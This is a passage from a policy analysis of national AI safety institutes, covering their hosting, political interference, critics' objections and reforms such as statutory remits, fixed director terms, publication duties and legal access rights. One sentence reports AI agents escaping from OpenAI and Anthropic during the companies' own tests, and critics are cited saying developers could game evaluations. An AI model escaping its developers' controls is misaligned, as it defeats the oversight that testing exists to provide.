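Ministers can quickly rename, move or redirect an institute that has no statutory basis. Britain and the United States have together made five such changes, counting three new names, one new American mandate and one new British host. Governments also used this freedom to open institutes within weeks, and Japan used it to turn its institute towards frontier models without waiting for parliament.

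A host's small decisions can matter as much as renaming an institute, and they are harder for outsiders to notice. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the US Commerce Department took down its announcement of three testing agreements in May 2026, and the page first showed an error message and later redirected readers to the center's own site. The public could no longer check the terms the department had announced.

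### More influence, less freedom

An institute close to a president or prime minister is more likely to be heard, but that leader also has more chances to interfere. Britain's institute has clearly benefited from this closeness. The American institute lost freedom before it gained any such benefit.

On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

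If that is right, the two men had a say in running the center by about April, the month the White House removed the center's director. In June Cairncross reportedly helped stop the center's reports. The center gained little visible influence during those months. Even if the move gets its officials a better hearing, their access would depend on the same people who could tell them to keep quiet.

An institute's subject can also require secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter, which needs discretion and secrecy. An institute that studies cyber-attacks will have to keep some results secret whichever part of the state hosts it, so the host has more influence over the results that don't need to be secret.

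### Have the critics been right?

Critics thought the first institutes were testing the wrong thing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* pointed out that most evaluations covered a model alone, not the products built from it. A model might answer medical questions well in a test but give poor advice in an app that cuts off the patient's history. Critics also said that developers could game the tests and that the tests neglected bias. Araujo and colleagues replied that no institute can cover everything at once, but each could publish and explain its priorities.

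Events have partly supported the critics. Britain and the United States both narrowed their institutes' remits in 2025, and Britain explicitly excluded bias. But institutes have begun to test agents doing everyday work, which is closer to how people use AI. Testing finished products would not have been enough either, because the agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests, before there was a product to examine.

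Other critics feared that a focus on safety would hold back innovation. So far the institutes have rarely had the power to delay anything. The clearest interruption was the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which the US center does not seem to have caused.

Supporters can also overstate the economic benefits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British firms and research groups that have grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit account for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Many of those jobs would probably exist without the institute, since companies also buy tests to satisfy customers and regulators.

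Critics said that institutes might duplicate the work of standards organisations, the UN or one another. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that governments should first work out which standards are missing. Araujo and colleagues add that established international organisations are often slow, and that some duplication is useful because a second tester may catch what the first missed.

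The most damaging overlap was within the US government. Some officials thought the June 2026 executive order gave a new group work that the US center was already doing, according to Hindustan Times. A second test can improve safety, but when two agencies compete to control the same test, the more expert one can be left out.

Institutes have handled overlap with one another better. Araujo and colleagues suggested that countries specialise, with Japan studying the control of computing power because of its role in the chip industry. Specialisation did emerge, but in Singapore's case it was in languages and everyday agents. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also records a discussion of regional institutes at an expert workshop in Oxford. The EU's AI Office is still the only founding body that serves a whole region.

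The Oxford workshop's participants suggested that institutes could test models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers. A tester needs secure rooms and the trust of developers, while a standards body needs open meetings where smaller companies and critics can object. A coordinator should avoid competing with the firms it coordinates. No single host is ideal for all three jobs, which is a good reason to divide them among different bodies. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set the requirements that testing firms must meet in sensitive sectors, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms.

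Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that a public institute's mission becomes unclear if companies also hire their own evaluators. But a company can limit a hired firm's access or stop using the firm after a bad result. A company can also limit a public institute's access under a voluntary agreement, but the institute does not need the company's fees and can use classified knowledge.

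The criticism about industry is the most serious, because an institute that needs developers' cooperation has a reason to be gentle with them. To limit this risk, Araujo and colleagues recommend openness and suggest leaving regulation to other agencies. They also think being part of government partly protects an institute from capture by companies.

There is little public evidence that institutes have been lenient with developers. The UK institute found serious gaps in every leading model it had examined by May 2026. Developers nevertheless value these institutes, and OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the center more money and support. That could mean the center is useful or undemanding, and its unpublished results make it hard for outsiders to tell which. Oduro objects to the center's formal role as industry's main contact in government, a role that no comparable body plays for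 the public.

The evidence is mixed for the fear that voluntary testing would weaken support for binding rules. Britain has had an institute for three years and still has no law on frontier models, although Labour promised one in 2024. Voluntary testing may have made it easier for Britain to delay. But the EU now enforces its law, and Australia and Japan plan new ones.

### What would more independence cost?

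Governments often make regulators independent so that companies can trust the rules to last beyond the next election. A testing institute has a greater need to convince the public and other governments that nobody has altered its findings. Research on regulators is still useful but offers no simple remedy, because Hanretty and Koop found that a country's rule of law matters more than an agency's formal protection.

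A law would protect an institute's duties and might also help with hiring, since specialists could expect the institute to outlast the government. The main drawbacks are that a law takes parliamentary time and makes the remit harder to change. If Britain had written the institute's 2023 remit into law, ministers would have needed a vote in Parliament to drop bias from it in 2025, which critics of that change would count as a benefit. Parliament could leave more flexibility by setting a broad duty to test advanced models for serious risks and letting the institute choose its methods.

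A law would protect an institute less against informal pressure. An official who phones to ask for a report to be delayed breaks no rule unless the law sets a publication date. Rules also protect people only if they can refuse an improper request without losing their jobs, which may be one reason why the rule of law matters more than the wording of an agency's statute.

A separate agency would have its own management and budget, but it would cost more to run. Just setting up a new British department costs at least twice the US center's annual appropriation, by the Institute for Government's estimate in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* A small agency should cost less than a department, but it would still need its own lawyers, accountants and security staff. It would also have no powerful host to defend it in budget talks.

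Separation that isn't set in law can also be short-lived. DSIT absorbed Building Digital UK, the executive agency for broadband, in November 2025, and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. A ministry can also give a body more freedom without moving it. DSIT named two of its parts as "functionally independent": the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises on rules for new technology. The AI institute did not get that status, which would have been an easy first step, though a minister could presumably have withdrawn it.

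A fixed term for the director, such as South Korea's, would add almost nothing to the budget. But a government might be stuck with a poor director, and three years is a long time in this field. The law should therefore allow dismissal for misconduct or serious failure, but not for an unwelcome finding.

This protection may be hard to provide in the United States. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. A director lower down, inside NIST, might be easier to protect than the head of a separate agency, so formally separating the institute from NIST could leave its director less secure.

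A duty to publish would address the US center's problem most directly. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, shares the data and sets standards. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker in a way that crash data could not. A duty to publish would need exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets.

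Officials can stretch exceptions to disclosure rules. The Information reports that even a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act did not get the White House to release key documents on its testing framework. A narrower rule, which would be harder to evade, could require an institute to announce within a month of a model's release that it had tested the model, name the risks it had examined and give a short result for each. A committee of legislators with security clearance could review anything the institute left out. Developers might share less if they expected a published summary, so the rule would work better if the institute also had a legal right of access.

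That right would have the most serious drawbacks of these reforms. The institute would need lawyers to enforce it, and developers would answer questions more cautiously. Parliament would also have to define access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a meeting of about 40 specialists, notes that there is still no shared working definition. If a law promised only "appropriate" access, a company could offer just a chat window when the institute's testers had asked for the model's internal workings and a version without safeguards.

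A government could give the legal right of access to a regulator and let the institute do the testing, as Australia plans to do. The two bodies would have to agree on which results the regulator could use as evidence, and a small country might struggle to staff both. The case for a legal right of access is strongest where the institute is already independent of ministers, because if it still relies on developers' goodwill, that independence may only make the institute easier for companies to influence.
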